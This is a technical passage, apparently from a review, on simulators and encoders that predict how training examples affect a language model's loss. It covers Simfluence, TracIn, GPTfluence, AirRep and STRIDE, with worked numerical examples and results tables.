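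The penalty also biases the fit towards a strong effect for examples about which the runs contain little evidence. A batch of four examples that each have no effect on the target must leave the loss unchanged. This requires $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, so each example needs $A = 0.25$ and $B = 0$. But the penalty pulls $A$ towards 0. If one of the four has $A = 0$, then $\alpha = 0.75$, and the simulator predicts that the batch cuts the loss by a quarter.

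These small distortions compound over training steps. If the penalty shrank each coefficient from 0.25 to 0.24, then $\alpha$ would be 0.96, and 64 steps on inert examples would reduce the simulated loss to about 7% of its starting value. The $B$ coefficients can offset some of this, and Guu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ based on the simulator's accuracy on separate runs, which presumably kept the error small. For batches of size $b$, penalizing $(A_i - 1/b)^2$ instead would remove the problem.

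### Diminishing returns and order

Guu and colleagues illustrate redundancy with two examples that each have $A = 0.5$ and $B = 0$, at a batch size of one. From a starting loss of 100, the first step reduces the loss to 50 and the second to 25. The examples are equally useful, but whichever comes second removes only half as much loss as the first. An additive predictor that learned "minus 50" for each would predict a loss of 0 after both steps, and −50 after another step on either example. The multiplicative form also handles repetition sensibly, predicting a loss of about 0.1 after ten steps on the same example.

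This case shows diminishing returns but no effect of order on the final model, because the loss ends at 25 either way. Order changes the result only if the examples pull the loss towards different levels. Suppose example 1 has $A = 0.5$ and $B = 0$, so its level is 0, and example 2 has $A = 0.5$ and $B = 20$, so its level is 40. Training on 1 and then 2 takes the loss from 100 to 50 to 45. The reverse order takes it from 100 to 70 to 35. The later example affects the final loss more, as one would expect of a model that partly forgets.

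The equation can even represent complete redundancy, where the second example adds nothing. Both examples then have $A = 0$ and $B = 50$, so the first lowers the loss from 100 to 50 and the second leaves it there. But an example with these coefficients sets the loss to 50 whatever it was before. If unrelated training had already lowered the loss to 20, the simulator would predict a jump back up to 50. It cannot represent two examples that are redundant with each other and independent of everything else. Diminishing returns also appear only between steps, because the coefficients within a batch are added together.

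### Facts that help only in combination

Some training examples help only in combination. Guu and colleagues give the case of a model that learns "Paris is in France" and later "France is in Europe", and can then work out that Paris is in Europe. Their simulator cannot represent this. Suppose the loss on "Paris is in Europe" is 4 at the start, 4 after either fact alone, and 1 after both. Just before the run reaches "France is in Europe", the loss is 4 whether or not the model has already learned that Paris is in France. The simulator carries forward only this loss, so it must predict the same result in both cases, even though the true result is 1 if the model has learned the earlier fact and 4 if it has not. If half of the fitting runs include the earlier fact, the best fit predicts 2.5, which is off by 1.5 in every run.

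There is an exception if the first fact changes the loss. If it lowers the loss from 4 to 3.9, for example, the coefficients $A = 30$ and $B = -116$ for the second fact would reproduce both outcomes exactly. But the second fact would then produce the same large drop after any other example that lowered the loss to 3.9, and the penalty discourages such extreme coefficients.

Giving the simulator more of the earlier losses doesn't help either when all of them were 4, because it needs a record of which facts the model has learned and those losses don't provide one. *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2024) tested a related simulator in which the next loss could depend on as many as ten previous ones. The rank correlation at the final step rose from 0.746 to 0.785 on a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, but it showed no such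 gain on a text-generation task.

Whether a simulator can safely ignore the combined effect of training examples depends on what it is predicting. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four language models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the separate facts. When asked where Russ's spouse was born, they usually answered correctly if they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately. A simulator that ignores the combined effect of the two facts would therefore be right about immediate answers, where there is no such effect, but wrong about answers with written reasoning. They also found that models could combine two new facts without written reasoning when both appeared in the same training document.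 Simfluence could handle this case because the document would be one example with its own coefficients.

The product-based predictors of *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* can represent combinations more directly. They need only one product, such as $u_1 u_2$ for two facts, to represent a question that requires several facts together. Like any other datamodel, they ignore the order of training examples.

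### TracIn and influence functions as additive simulators

If we fix $\alpha$ at 1, the equation loses its multiplicative part and becomes $L_t = L_{t-1} + \beta(c_t)$. Take a batch size of one and no penalty, and let $T_i$ be the set of steps that used example $i$. The fit then minimises

$$\sum_{t \in T_i} \big(L_t - L_{t-1} - B_i\big)^2$$

and the best $B_i$ is the average change in loss over those steps:

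$$\hat B_i = -\frac{1}{|T_i|} \sum_{t \in T_i} \big(L_{t-1} - L_t\big)$$

The sum on the right is TracIn-Ideal, the exact tally of loss drops from which Pruthi and colleagues derive TracIn. The two quantities differ only in sign and in the factor $1/|T_i|$, which is the same for all examples if they appear equally often. TracIn-Ideal is therefore an additive simulator fitted to a single run. Its scores add up to the total fall in loss over that run, since the intermediate losses cancel. But if two examples are redundant, most of the credit goes to the one that came first.

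Pruthi and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the exact version to larger batches, because a batch produces one drop in loss and there is no rule for dividing it among the examples. Regression over many runs offers a way to estimate each example's share, since each example appears alongside different ones at different times.

The practical version, TracIn-CP, replaces observed drops with hypothetical ones. At a saved checkpoint $\theta_k$, imagine one step of gradient descent on example $z_i$. The parameters would move by $-\eta_k \nabla L(z_i;\theta_k)$, and the loss on the test example $z'$ would change by approximately $-\eta_k \nabla L(z_i;\theta_k) \cdot \nabla L(z';\theta_k)$. Averaging these imagined changes over $K$ checkpoints gives

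$$\hat B_i = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_k) \cdot \nabla L(z';\theta_k)$$

which is the TracIn-CP score, again up to sign and a constant. For influence functions, the imagined step starts from the final parameters $\theta_T$ and is a Newton step, $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta_T)$. Gradient descent moves straight down the slope, whereas a Newton step also uses the curvature of the loss. The result is $\hat B_i = -\nabla L(z_i;\theta_T)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z';\theta_T)$, the formula of Koh and Liang with the sign reversed from the version given earlier.

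All of these methods supply values for $B$ and leave out $A$, so none of them can represent diminishing returns. As Pruthi and colleagues note, hypothetical steps have the advantage that they can use examples that were never in the training set. Simfluence has no coefficients for such examples.

But the imagined step has to resemble a real one. TracIn-CP assumes plain gradient descent, while most fine-tuning of language models uses optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the update for each parameter. Guu and colleagues found that the loss trajectories from TracIn-CP often had a reasonable shape but the wrong scale. The optimizer also affects how examples are ranked. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that estimates the effect of removing an example from one step and follows that effect through the rest of the run. For the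 language model GPT-2, at the highest learning rate tested on it, accounting for the actual optimizer instead of assuming plain gradient descent raised the rank correlation between estimated and real effects of removal from 0.372 to 0.734. The remaining error came mostly from the linear approximation at each step, and it grew with the learning rate and the number of steps remaining.

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit for MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method of computing derivatives through every training step. They trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, removed parts of the data and retrained. In four windows of 100 steps, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. Over a full run of about 30,000 steps, the calculation overflowed, and a stabilised version had an LDS of only 0.17 to 0.22. A simulator fitted to observed losses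 avoids these approximations but has to assume a simple equation.

### The 2023 experiments

Guu and colleagues tested Simfluence on the fine-tuning of two language models, T0 and T5, each with about three billion parameters. The tasks were RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), COPA (choosing which sentence plausibly comes next) and Winogrande (identifying what a pronoun refers to). Some runs updated all the parameters, and others used IA3, which updates only a small number of them. In each setting, they randomly split 32 runs into 20 for fitting, two for choosing $\lambda$ and ten for testing. Each RTE or COPA run used 64 examples chosen at random from 100, and each Winogrande run used 1,024 chosen at random from 1,536.

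The table compares the full equation with the additive form. Error is the mean squared error, and rank correlation is the final-step Spearman correlation.

| Task, model and tuning | Error, additive | Error, full equation | Rank correlation, additive | Rank correlation, full equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, T0, IA3 | 3.096 | 0.819 | 0.543 | 0.887 |
| COPA, T0, IA3 | 2.506 | 1.503 | 0.786 | 0.886 |
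| RTE, T0, all parameters | 7.385 | 6.709 | 0.451 | 0.813 |
| COPA, T0, all parameters | 0.296 | 0.272 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| RTE, T5, all parameters | 14.531 | 2.290 | 0.122 | 0.399 |
| COPA, T5, all parameters | 0.801 | 0.175 | 0.368 | 0.565 |
| Winogrande, T5, all parameters | 7.060 | 0.910 | 0.256 | 0.383 |

The full equation did better than the additive form on both measures in every setting, which is good evidence that effects on the loss are partly multiplicative. On COPA with T5, a version with only the $A$ coefficients reached a rank correlation of 0.672, compared with 0.565 for the full equation, so the effects may sometimes be mainly multiplicative.

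For RTE with IA3, the results also show how much accuracy TracIn-CP loses by relying on hypothetical steps. Its rank correlation was 0.034 even when it used every step of all 20 fitting runs. The additive simulator, which has the same form but learns from real losses, reached 0.543, and adding the multiplicative part raised this to 0.887. TracIn-CP's error was 3.733 even though Guu and colleagues rescaled its predictions using the true losses of the test runs, which if anything favoured it.

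The simulator worked best on T0 with IA3 and worst on T5 with all parameters updated, where the rank correlation was between 0.383 and 0.565. Guu and colleagues had no explanation for the difference. The errors also varied widely between test runs. For RTE on T0 with all parameters updated, the full equation's mean error was 6.709 with a standard deviation of 14.756, so the error must have been very large in a few runs.

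The experiments also tested the effect of order only indirectly. Every test run, like the fitting runs, used a random selection of examples from the same pool in a random order. None used a deliberately designed curriculum, such as one that puts the hard examples last or repeats one example ten times. Simfluence, unlike a datamodel, can make predictions about such curricula, but those predictions remain extrapolations from random runs.

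### Where fixed coefficients run out

Simfluence gives each example one pair of coefficients for all runs and all steps. Guu and colleagues acknowledge that real training also depends on the model's parameters, the optimizer's state and the learning rate, which the equation omits. Their setting was favourable because each run was short and began from a pre-trained model. Training from scratch looks much harder. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the rank correlations between the scores were at most 0.09. If a block's effect varies this much between runs, a coefficient averaged over runs can capture little of it.

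The effects of whole categories were more stable. In every run, the most helpful and the most harmful blocks came disproportionately from worked examples and lists of arithmetic facts. This suggests that step-by-step simulators may be more reliable for groups of data than for single examples. *RegMix-D* (2026) applies step-by-step simulation to groups, predicting the next loss from the current loss, the training step and each data source's share of the data.

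An independent comparison by Liu and colleagues also found more mixed results than those from 2023. They ran Simfluence and TracIn-CP on Pythia, a family of open language models, and averaged the results over five tasks. Simfluence ranked final losses better at all three model sizes they reported. At 410 million parameters, its correlation was 0.779, against 0.421 for TracIn-CP, but its squared error was larger, at 0.770 against 0.413 for the version of TracIn-CP that used all steps. Simfluence had the smaller error at one billion and 2.8 billion parameters.

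The simulator's most practical limit is that it has no coefficients for a new training example until someone has done runs that include it. If the regression has a penalty, it sets $A = 0$ and $B = 0$ for an example missing from the runs, and in a batch of four the simulator then predicts a large drop in loss that is not real. Guu and colleagues proposed computing the coefficients from the content of the examples instead of learning a separate pair for each, and Liu and colleagues built such a simulator, GPTfluence, in 2024.

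## Simulators that read the training examples

Simfluence keeps a table with a separate pair of coefficients for every combination of training example and target, so 1,000 training examples and 100 targets need 200,000 numbers. A featurized simulator replaces the table with a function that takes embeddings of the training example's text and the target's text, and outputs a measure of how the training example affects the target.

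A simulator that reads the training examples can make predictions about any text that can be embedded, including texts that appear in none of the fitting runs. It uses the same parameters for all targets, so each measured loss helps to fit the predictions for every other target. But it has to assume that texts with similar embeddings have similar effects on training, which may not hold for a given encoder (the network that turns texts into embeddings).

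### Coefficients computed from text

GPTfluence, the simulator of Liu and colleagues, keeps Simfluence's equation and changes where the coefficients come from. A pre-trained sentence encoder turns training example $z_i$ into an embedding $h_i$ and the test example $z'$ into an embedding $h'$. Learned matrices then project both embeddings, and the coefficients are inner products of the results:

$$A_i = (W^\top h_i)\cdot(U^\top h'), \qquad B_i = (W'^\top h_i)\cdot(U'^\top h')$$

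If the projections are (0.2, 0.1) for the training example and (1, 0.5) for the test example, then $A_i$ = 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25. In a batch of four, that is the value for an example with no effect, as long as $B_i$ is 0.

The coefficients of a batch are again the sums over its members, and the simulator applies them step by step:

$$\phi_t = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j(c_t)\,\phi_{t-j} + \beta(c_t)$$

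Here $\phi_t$ is the loss or any other metric after step $t$, and $n$ is the number of earlier values used in the prediction, each with its own pair of matrices. The main experiments use $n = 1$, which gives the Markov form of Simfluence. Because the projections are linear, the prediction depends on a batch only through the sum of its examples' embeddings, so the simulator, like Simfluence, cannot represent interactions between examples in a batch.

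The fit still minimises squared error with a penalty on large parameters, but it can no longer be solved exactly because $W$ and $U$ multiply each other. Liu and colleagues instead train 11.4 million parameters by gradient descent and freeze the encoder, hoping to preserve what it has learned about language in general. A new example should get roughly the same coefficients as similar texts, rather than the zeros that Simfluence's penalty produces.

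### Results on examples from the fitting runs

Liu and colleagues recorded 352 training runs of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In some runs, they fine-tuned the 410-million-parameter model on one of five tasks. In the others, they did instruction tuning, which meant mixing the tasks and adding a written instruction to each example. Each single-task run drew 128 examples from a pool of 200. Both simulators then predicted the results of five runs not used to fit them.

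Two of the five tasks, WebNLG (describing structured data in sentences) and German–English translation, involve generating text. For these, Liu and colleagues also predicted BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the output shares with a reference text, and ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest word sequence the two share. Neither score has a gradient, so the comparison leaves out TracIn.

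The table gives averages over tasks for the 410-million-parameter model, with the same measures of error and rank correlation that Guu and colleagues used.

| Output and type of training | Error, Simfluence | Error, GPTfluence | Rank correlation, Simfluence | Rank correlation, GPTfluence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, instruction tuning | 0.770 | 0.093 | 0.779 | 0.860 |
| Loss, single task | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.931 | 0.933 |
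| BLEU, instruction tuning | 27.81 | 8.41 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| BLEU, single task | 37.72 | 37.12 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| ROUGE-L, instruction tuning | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.820 | 0.880 |
| ROUGE-L, single task | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.751 | 0.805 |

GPTfluence cut the error in predicted loss by almost 90% in instruction tuning. The gain was much smaller in single-task fine-tuning, and there was none on RTE (0.036 against 0.035). The typical error in predicted BLEU in single-task runs was about six points on a 100-point scale with either simulator.

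Liu and colleagues suggest that the gain is uneven because the more varied data of instruction tuning exposes the inefficiency of learning each example's coefficients separately. The number of recorded steps supports this explanation. If the instruction-tuning runs drew on 200 examples from each of six tasks, as the set-up implies (a summarisation task was added to the mixture), Simfluence had 2,400 coefficients per target and about 7,800 recorded steps, or just over three steps per coefficient. In the single-task runs it had 400 coefficients and 2,400 steps, or six per coefficient. A simulator with shared parameters should help most when Simfluence has the fewest steps per coefficient.

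The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to Simfluence. At least for the single-task runs, Liu and colleagues fitted it by gradient descent with early stopping, even though the fitting problem has an exact solution.

Liu and colleagues also varied the design of GPTfluence. A small BERT-type sentence encoder worked better than encoders taken from the Pythia models, and a larger Pythia encoder was not always better than a smaller one. They think BERT may do better because it uses the words on both sides of each word, while Pythia uses only the words before it. Letting the prediction depend on ten earlier values instead of one lowered the rank correlation for BLEU on WebNLG from 0.80 to 0.74. Recording the target only every tenth step of a fitting run, and using that value for the steps in between, saves almost 90% of the time spent collecting data. With these records, GPTfluence still had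 a comparable error and ranked final losses better than Simfluence.

### Examples the simulator has never met

All these tests used training examples and targets that also appeared in the fitting runs. These simulators take text as input so that they can make predictions about new examples, which Liu and colleagues tested in an appendix. The table shows their results for loss, with the ordinary tests on the 410-million-parameter model for comparison.

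| Task | New to the simulator | Error, single task | Rank correlation, single task | Error, instruction tuning | Rank correlation, instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Nothing | 0.036 | 0.746 | 0.220 | 0.644 |
| RTE | Training examples | 0.346 | 0.913 | 0.781 | −0.082 |
| RTE | Test examples | 0.351 | −0.024 | 1.137 | −0.011 |
| RTE | Both | 0.984 | −0.024 | 1.110 | −0.047 |
| WebNLG | Nothing | 0.011 | 0.985 | 0.002 | 0.994 |
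| WebNLG | Training examples | 1.251 | 0.892 | 2.398 | 0.358 |
| WebNLG | Test examples | 0.403 | 0.123 | 22.627 | 0.247 |
| WebNLG | Both | 0.886 | 0.190 | 2.708 | 0.072 |

In the single-task runs, new training examples raised the simulator's error about tenfold on RTE and more than a hundredfold on WebNLG, so Liu and colleagues are too generous in calling its performance on new training data "mostly satisfactory". The rank correlations in those runs were about 0.9, but they are weak evidence that the simulator captured the effects of the new examples, because every simulation starts from the real initial loss of each test example. A predictor that assumed no learning would rank the test examples by these initial losses. This order probably changes little in a short run, especially on RTE, where the learning rate was only a fortieth of the one that Sun and colleagues used to produce data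 for AirRep.

The simulator failed on new test examples. Although it received their starting losses, it ranked their final losses no better than chance on RTE and barely better than chance on WebNLG. Using the starting loss as the prediction might well have worked better.

A likely reason is that the single-task pools contained only 200 distinct training texts each. Recording more steps of the same runs adds equations but no new texts, and a function of text must be trained on many different texts before it can generalise. Guu and colleagues' idea of computing coefficients from content may still be sound, but these experiments do not show that it works on new data.

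### Ranking training sets instead of predicting losses

AirRep, the simulator of Sun and colleagues, learned from far more varied data. They drew 100,000 training texts and 10,000 test texts from a large dataset, sampled 100 subsets of 1,000 training texts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on each subset. They repeated this 100 times, for a total of 10,000 fine-tuned copies. They measured each copy's loss on all 10,000 test texts from its round, which gave about 100 million labels. A shared encoder can learn from all of these labels, whereas a simulator fitted separately to each target could use only the small share that belongs to that target.

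The encoder starts as GTE-Small, a general text-embedding model with 30 million parameters. Unlike the encoder in GPTfluence, its weights change during fitting, so the embeddings come to reflect influence on training as well as similarity of meaning. Sun and colleagues fitted one version to FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, and another to UltraChat, a collection of conversations.

To score a set $S$ for a test example $x$, AirRep first computes the inner product $s_i = \mathrm{Enc}(x)\cdot\mathrm{Enc}(z_i)$ for each member $z_i$. It then combines these scores by attention pooling, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the scores:

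$$f(x, S) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i\, s_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{|s_i|}}{\sum_{j} e^{|s_j|}}$$

The absolute value means that strongly harmful examples get a large weight too. With three invented examples, the calculation is as follows.

| Example | Score $s_i$ | $e^{\lvert s_i\rvert}$ | Weight $\alpha_i$ | $\alpha_i s_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
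| C | −1.0 | 2.72 | 0.23 | −0.23 |

The set scores 1.10, rather than the plain average of 0.50, because A gets more than half of the total weight. In a set of 1,000 texts of which only a few matter for a given question, this weighting keeps the many irrelevant texts from outweighing the relevant ones. Each text's weight also depends on the other texts in the set. Adding a second copy of A raises the score from 1.10 to 1.44, while a plain sum would rise from 1.5 to 3.5. In this respect, the formula can represent redundancy better than an additive datamodel.

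But the weights always add up to 1, so the score of a set can never exceed that of its best member. A alone scores 2.0, and adding B, which is mildly helpful, lowers the score to 1.73. Scores are therefore comparable only between sets of about the same size. For the same reason, the formula can't represent two facts that are useless separately but valuable together.

**The fitting objective.** Sun and colleagues could have fitted AirRep to the measured losses by regression, as in the simulators described so far. They chose a ranking objective because the usual question in attribution is which set helped most, and the exact loss matters less. For each test example, they first put the losses from different subsets on a common scale:

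$$r_i = -\,\frac{\ell_i - \mathrm{mean}(\ell)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss after training on subset $S_i$, and the mean and variance run over the 100 subsets in the same round. A higher $r_i$ means a more helpful subset. With $f_i$ for the predicted score of $S_i$, the fit minimises

$$-\sum_{i,j:\; r_i > r_j} w_{ij}\, \log \sigma(f_i - f_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose subset 1 really was better than subset 2 by 1.2, and the weight $w_{12}$ is also 1.2. If AirRep puts subset 1 ahead by 0.3, the pair adds 0.67 to the total. If it puts subset 2 ahead by 0.3, the pair adds 1.03.

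The weight is zero when the real gap is below 0.1, because a gap that small may come from the random seed. Otherwise, the weight equals the gap, up to a maximum of 5. Regression has no such filter, so it would also fit differences that are mostly noise.

The ranking objective does not capture the size of the effect, because it uses only differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score for some test example leaves the objective unchanged. AirRep can therefore predict that one dataset will help more than another with a given test example, but not whether either will lower the loss by 0.01 or by 1, or at all. It also gives a set of training examples the same score whatever their order. A developer who wants to know whether the loss will have levelled off by step 200 needs a simulator such as GPTfluence, which predicts a value for every step. AirRep suits a developer who has twenty candidate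 datasets of equal size and can train on only one.

### How well AirRep ranks

Sun and colleagues tested AirRep on four datasets, training 100 models on random subsets of each. The strongest gradient-based competitor was LoGra, an efficient form of influence functions that stores a compressed gradient for each example. The table gives the LDS, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Numbers stored per example | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Mean |
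|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Small, before fitting | 384 | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.14 | 26.80 | 7.65 |
| LoGra | 18,432 | 19.75 | 12.38 | 14.88 | 26.82 | 18.45 |
| AirRep | 384 | 21.11 | 22.58 | 15.14 | 46.08 | 26.23 |

AirRep has a clearly higher mean, but about 95% of its lead comes from Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, and SafeRLHF, a set of safe and unsafe answers. On FLAN and Tulu the two methods are close. SafeRLHF looks unusual, since GTE-Small matched LoGra there without any fitting, so general similarity between texts seems to predict a good deal about that dataset. Sun and colleagues also gave each gradient method a single checkpoint, although TracIn and LESS (another gradient method) normally combine several. For every dataset except FLAN, the checkpoint came from a model fine-tuned on UltraChat rather than on that dataset.

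Fitting the encoder improved results more than attention pooling did. The fitted encoder had a mean LDS of 19.82 with a plain average, and attention pooling added 6.41 points. Adding attention to GTE-Small or LoGra without any fitting barely helped. The plain-average version is additive for sets of equal size, so the gain from attention suggests that a non-additive form helps on such data.

AirRep passed several tests of transfer. None of the evaluation examples appeared in its fitting runs, and Alpaca, Tulu and SafeRLHF are different datasets from FLAN and UltraChat. This is much stronger evidence of generalisation to new text than the appendix on GPTfluence provides, because the LDS ranks training sets, not test examples. On FLAN, AirRep fitted to labels from the half-billion-parameter model also worked for Qwen models of up to seven billion parameters, where it roughly matched the best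 gradient methods. It also transferred to LLaMA-1B, a model from another family, and beat LoGra scores computed on LLaMA-1B itself.

In another test, Sun and colleagues found the highest-scoring training example for each test example and checked whether both came from the same task. On FLAN, the tasks matched for 51% of test examples with GTE-Small and 86% with AirRep, even though AirRep was fitted without task labels. On SafeRLHF, where a match meant that both answers were safe or both unsafe, accuracy fell from 91% with GTE-Small to 87% with AirRep. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of harmful content in UltraChat, which suggests that fitting an encoder to one kind of data can make it less accurate on another.

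They also used AirRep to choose 1,000 training examples for each of 66 tasks, and the resulting models did about as well as those trained on data chosen by gradient methods. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) later ran the same kind of test and found average scores of 49.66 for AirRep, 49.94 for LoGra and 42.97 for random selection. But TF-IDF, a decades-old formula that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones, reached 49.47, so data selection of this kind hardly distinguishes good influence predictors from simple word matching.

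Pre-training is a harder case for AirRep. Dagli and colleagues tested it on language models that they had pre-trained, with 286 million to 897 million parameters. On the smallest model, the LDS (again times 100) was 10.1 for GTE-Small, 11.1 for AirRep as Sun and colleagues had fitted it, 14.1 for an AirRep refitted to pre-training data, and 11.3 for LoGra. The first three ranked in the same order on the larger models. Most of what the encoder had learned from fine-tuning runs therefore did not carry over to pre-training, but refitting helped.

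### Less expensive labels

AirRep's labels come from complete fine-tuning runs, and later encoders learn from less. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, take a checkpoint from the middle of pre-training, train it on one text and then on a second, and record how far the loss falls on a fixed set of reference tasks. They fit an encoder to the results for many such pairs. If $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the predicted individual effects of the two texts, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity of their embeddings on a scale from −1 to 1, the prediction for the pair is

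$$I_1 + a\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{sim}}{b}\right) I_2$$

with $a$ and $b$ learned from the data, both starting at 1. Take two texts that would each lower the loss by 0.5. At the starting values, the formula predicts a joint effect of 0.5 if their embeddings are identical, 1.0 if the similarity is 0, and 1.5 if it is −1. The first figure is right for fully redundant examples. For larger sets, Yu and colleagues add up the predictions for pairs.

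They then used this encoder to select pre-training data and measured the average score on 22 benchmarks. For a model with 412 million parameters, the score was 0.235, compared with 0.223 for an earlier method that scores each text individually and 0.214 for random data. With 1.4 billion parameters, the three scores were 0.307, 0.303 and 0.295, so the benefit of modelling pairs shrank to about 1%.

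The formula bases interaction on similarity, treating similar texts as redundant and very dissimilar ones as complementary. This is a sensible default, but it fails when two facts on the same subject help only together. The encoder also has only one target, the reference loss, which is built into its labels, so studying another behaviour would require collecting new labels.

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) does not use measured training effects. Its encoder learns to reproduce the similarity between the gradients of two examples at a single checkpoint of the target model. These labels are much easier to collect, and 300 examples were enough for the encoder to predict the target model's gradient rankings better than gradients from smaller models did. But the encoder inherits any flaws in the gradient scores. In a test of finding 66 toxic examples among 10,000, its average precision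 was 0.646, compared with 0.544 for the same encoder before fitting and 0.659 for LESS. Kachler and colleagues warn that its performance drops significantly on data unlike the data it was fitted to, so changing the source of the labels did not remove this problem, which GPTfluence also had.

### What the text does not determine

AirRep takes only the training texts and the test example as input, so its prediction is the same for every model. One can therefore fit it on a small model and apply it to a large one without further work. But a new chemistry text may barely improve a model already trained on thousands of chemistry textbooks and greatly improve one trained on none. If two models would rank two datasets differently, AirRep must be wrong about at least one of the models.

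GPTfluence partly accounts for what a model already knows, because it takes the current loss on the target as an input. If the model already does well on a chemistry question, its loss starts low, and the multiplicative coefficient predicts a smaller drop. But the loss on one question is a poor summary of what a model knows. The text alone does not determine a training example's effect. Subliminal learning is an extreme case, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output, mainly when both started from the same parameters.

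Encoders can also miss small changes that alter what an example teaches. Changing the label of a film review from "positive" to "negative" reverses the lesson, but because only one word differs, the embedding of the whole text may hardly change. Liu and colleagues gave the wrong label to 40% of the reviews in a training set and used GPTfluence to look for them. It found them at about the same rate as a random search and at a slightly lower rate than TracIn, although correcting the examples it ranked highest produced a more accurate classifier than correcting those chosen by TracIn or at random. Encoders can also cut off long examples. The encoder in their instruction-tuning experiments accepted at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), while most of the models they trained accepted 2,048, so text beyond the first 512 tokens could affect the model without affecting the prediction.

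The opposite error is to infer influence from resemblance alone. Dagli and colleagues found that AirRep retrieved leaked copies of test questions about equally well whether or not the model had memorised them.

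## Imitating training on a subset by adjusting a frozen model

STRIDE, which Dagli and colleagues released in June 2026, works on one particular model, unlike AirRep, whose predictions are the same for every model. It needs no fitting runs. It keeps the additive form of a linear datamodel, but Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on every subset, while STRIDE learns a small adjustment to one finished model in place of each of those runs. Few researchers could pre-train a language model hundreds of times, so a faithful substitute would make datamodels practical for much larger models.

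### One adjustment per subset

Dagli and colleagues assign each of the $n$ training examples at random to 10 of $K$ = 1,000 subsets. They freeze the model, so that its own parameters no longer change, and learn an adjustment for each subset $k$:

$$\tilde{o}_k(x) = o_x + B_\psi(h_x)\,a_k$$

Here $o_x$ is the model's list of logits for input $x$, one for each possible output, and $h_x$ is the list of numbers that one chosen layer computes for $x$. The small network $B_\psi$, which all the subsets share, condenses $h_x$ to $r$ numbers, usually 32. The matrix $a_k$ belongs to subset $k$ and turns these numbers into a shift in every logit. For example, suppose $r$ = 2, the condensed numbers are (0.5, −1), and the column of $a_k$ for the token "gold" is (0.4, −0.2). The logit for "gold" then rises by 0.5 × 0.4 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 0.4.

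The implementation for language models is more compact, since each subset has only $r$ numbers of its own. These multiply the $r$ outputs of the shared network. The result passes through a shared matrix and is added to the model's activations at the chosen layer, and the later layers run as usual.

Training chooses the shared network and all the adjustments together by minimising a sum of three losses. The fidelity loss rewards an adjustment for improving the model's predictions on the subset's own texts:

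$$F_k = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in A_k}\Big[-\sum_{t} \omega_t \log p_k(x_t)\Big]$$

where $A_k$ is the subset and $p_k(x_t)$ is the probability that the adjusted model gives to the actual token at position $t$. The weight $\omega_t$ is zero for the words of an instruction, so that in instruction tuning only the answer counts.

On its own, this loss would also reward an adjustment that changes the model's predictions on every text. The stability loss prevents this by penalising any change in the predicted probabilities on random examples from outside the subset. It measures the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

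The linearity loss prepares for the second phase, which assumes that effects are additive. It fits an additive predictor to the effects of the adjustments and penalises the remaining error. Because STRIDE optimises the adjustments to have additive effects, a good additive fit is no evidence that real training is additive.

On a language model with 286 million parameters, STRIDE had an LDS of 0.158. Removing the linearity loss reduced the LDS to 0.096, removing the stability loss reduced it to 0.056, and removing the fidelity loss reduced it to 0.012.

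### Many influences from few measurements

In the second phase, one applies every adjustment to a target $x$ and records how far each lowers the loss:

$$y_{x,k} = L(o_x) - L(\tilde{o}_k(x))$$

The unknowns are the influences $w$ of the $n$ training examples on that target. If $M$ is the table of membership vectors, with one row per subset, STRIDE estimates them by L1-penalised regression:

$$\hat{w}(x) = \arg\min_{w}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert y_x - Mw\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert_1$$

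This is the regression used for datamodels, apart from the choice of $\lambda$. Ilyas and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each test image by checking predictions against held-out trained models. STRIDE has no such models, so it sets $\lambda$ to 80% of the value at which every weight becomes zero.

The largest experiment had 1,000 measurements and about 11.4 million unknown influences, so infinitely many sets of values fit the data. Compressive sensing, a technique from signal processing, can solve such problems when almost all the unknowns are zero.

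| Subset | Members | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.4 |
| 2 | A, D, E | 0 |
| 3 | B, D, F | 0.4 |
| 4 | C, E, F | 0 |

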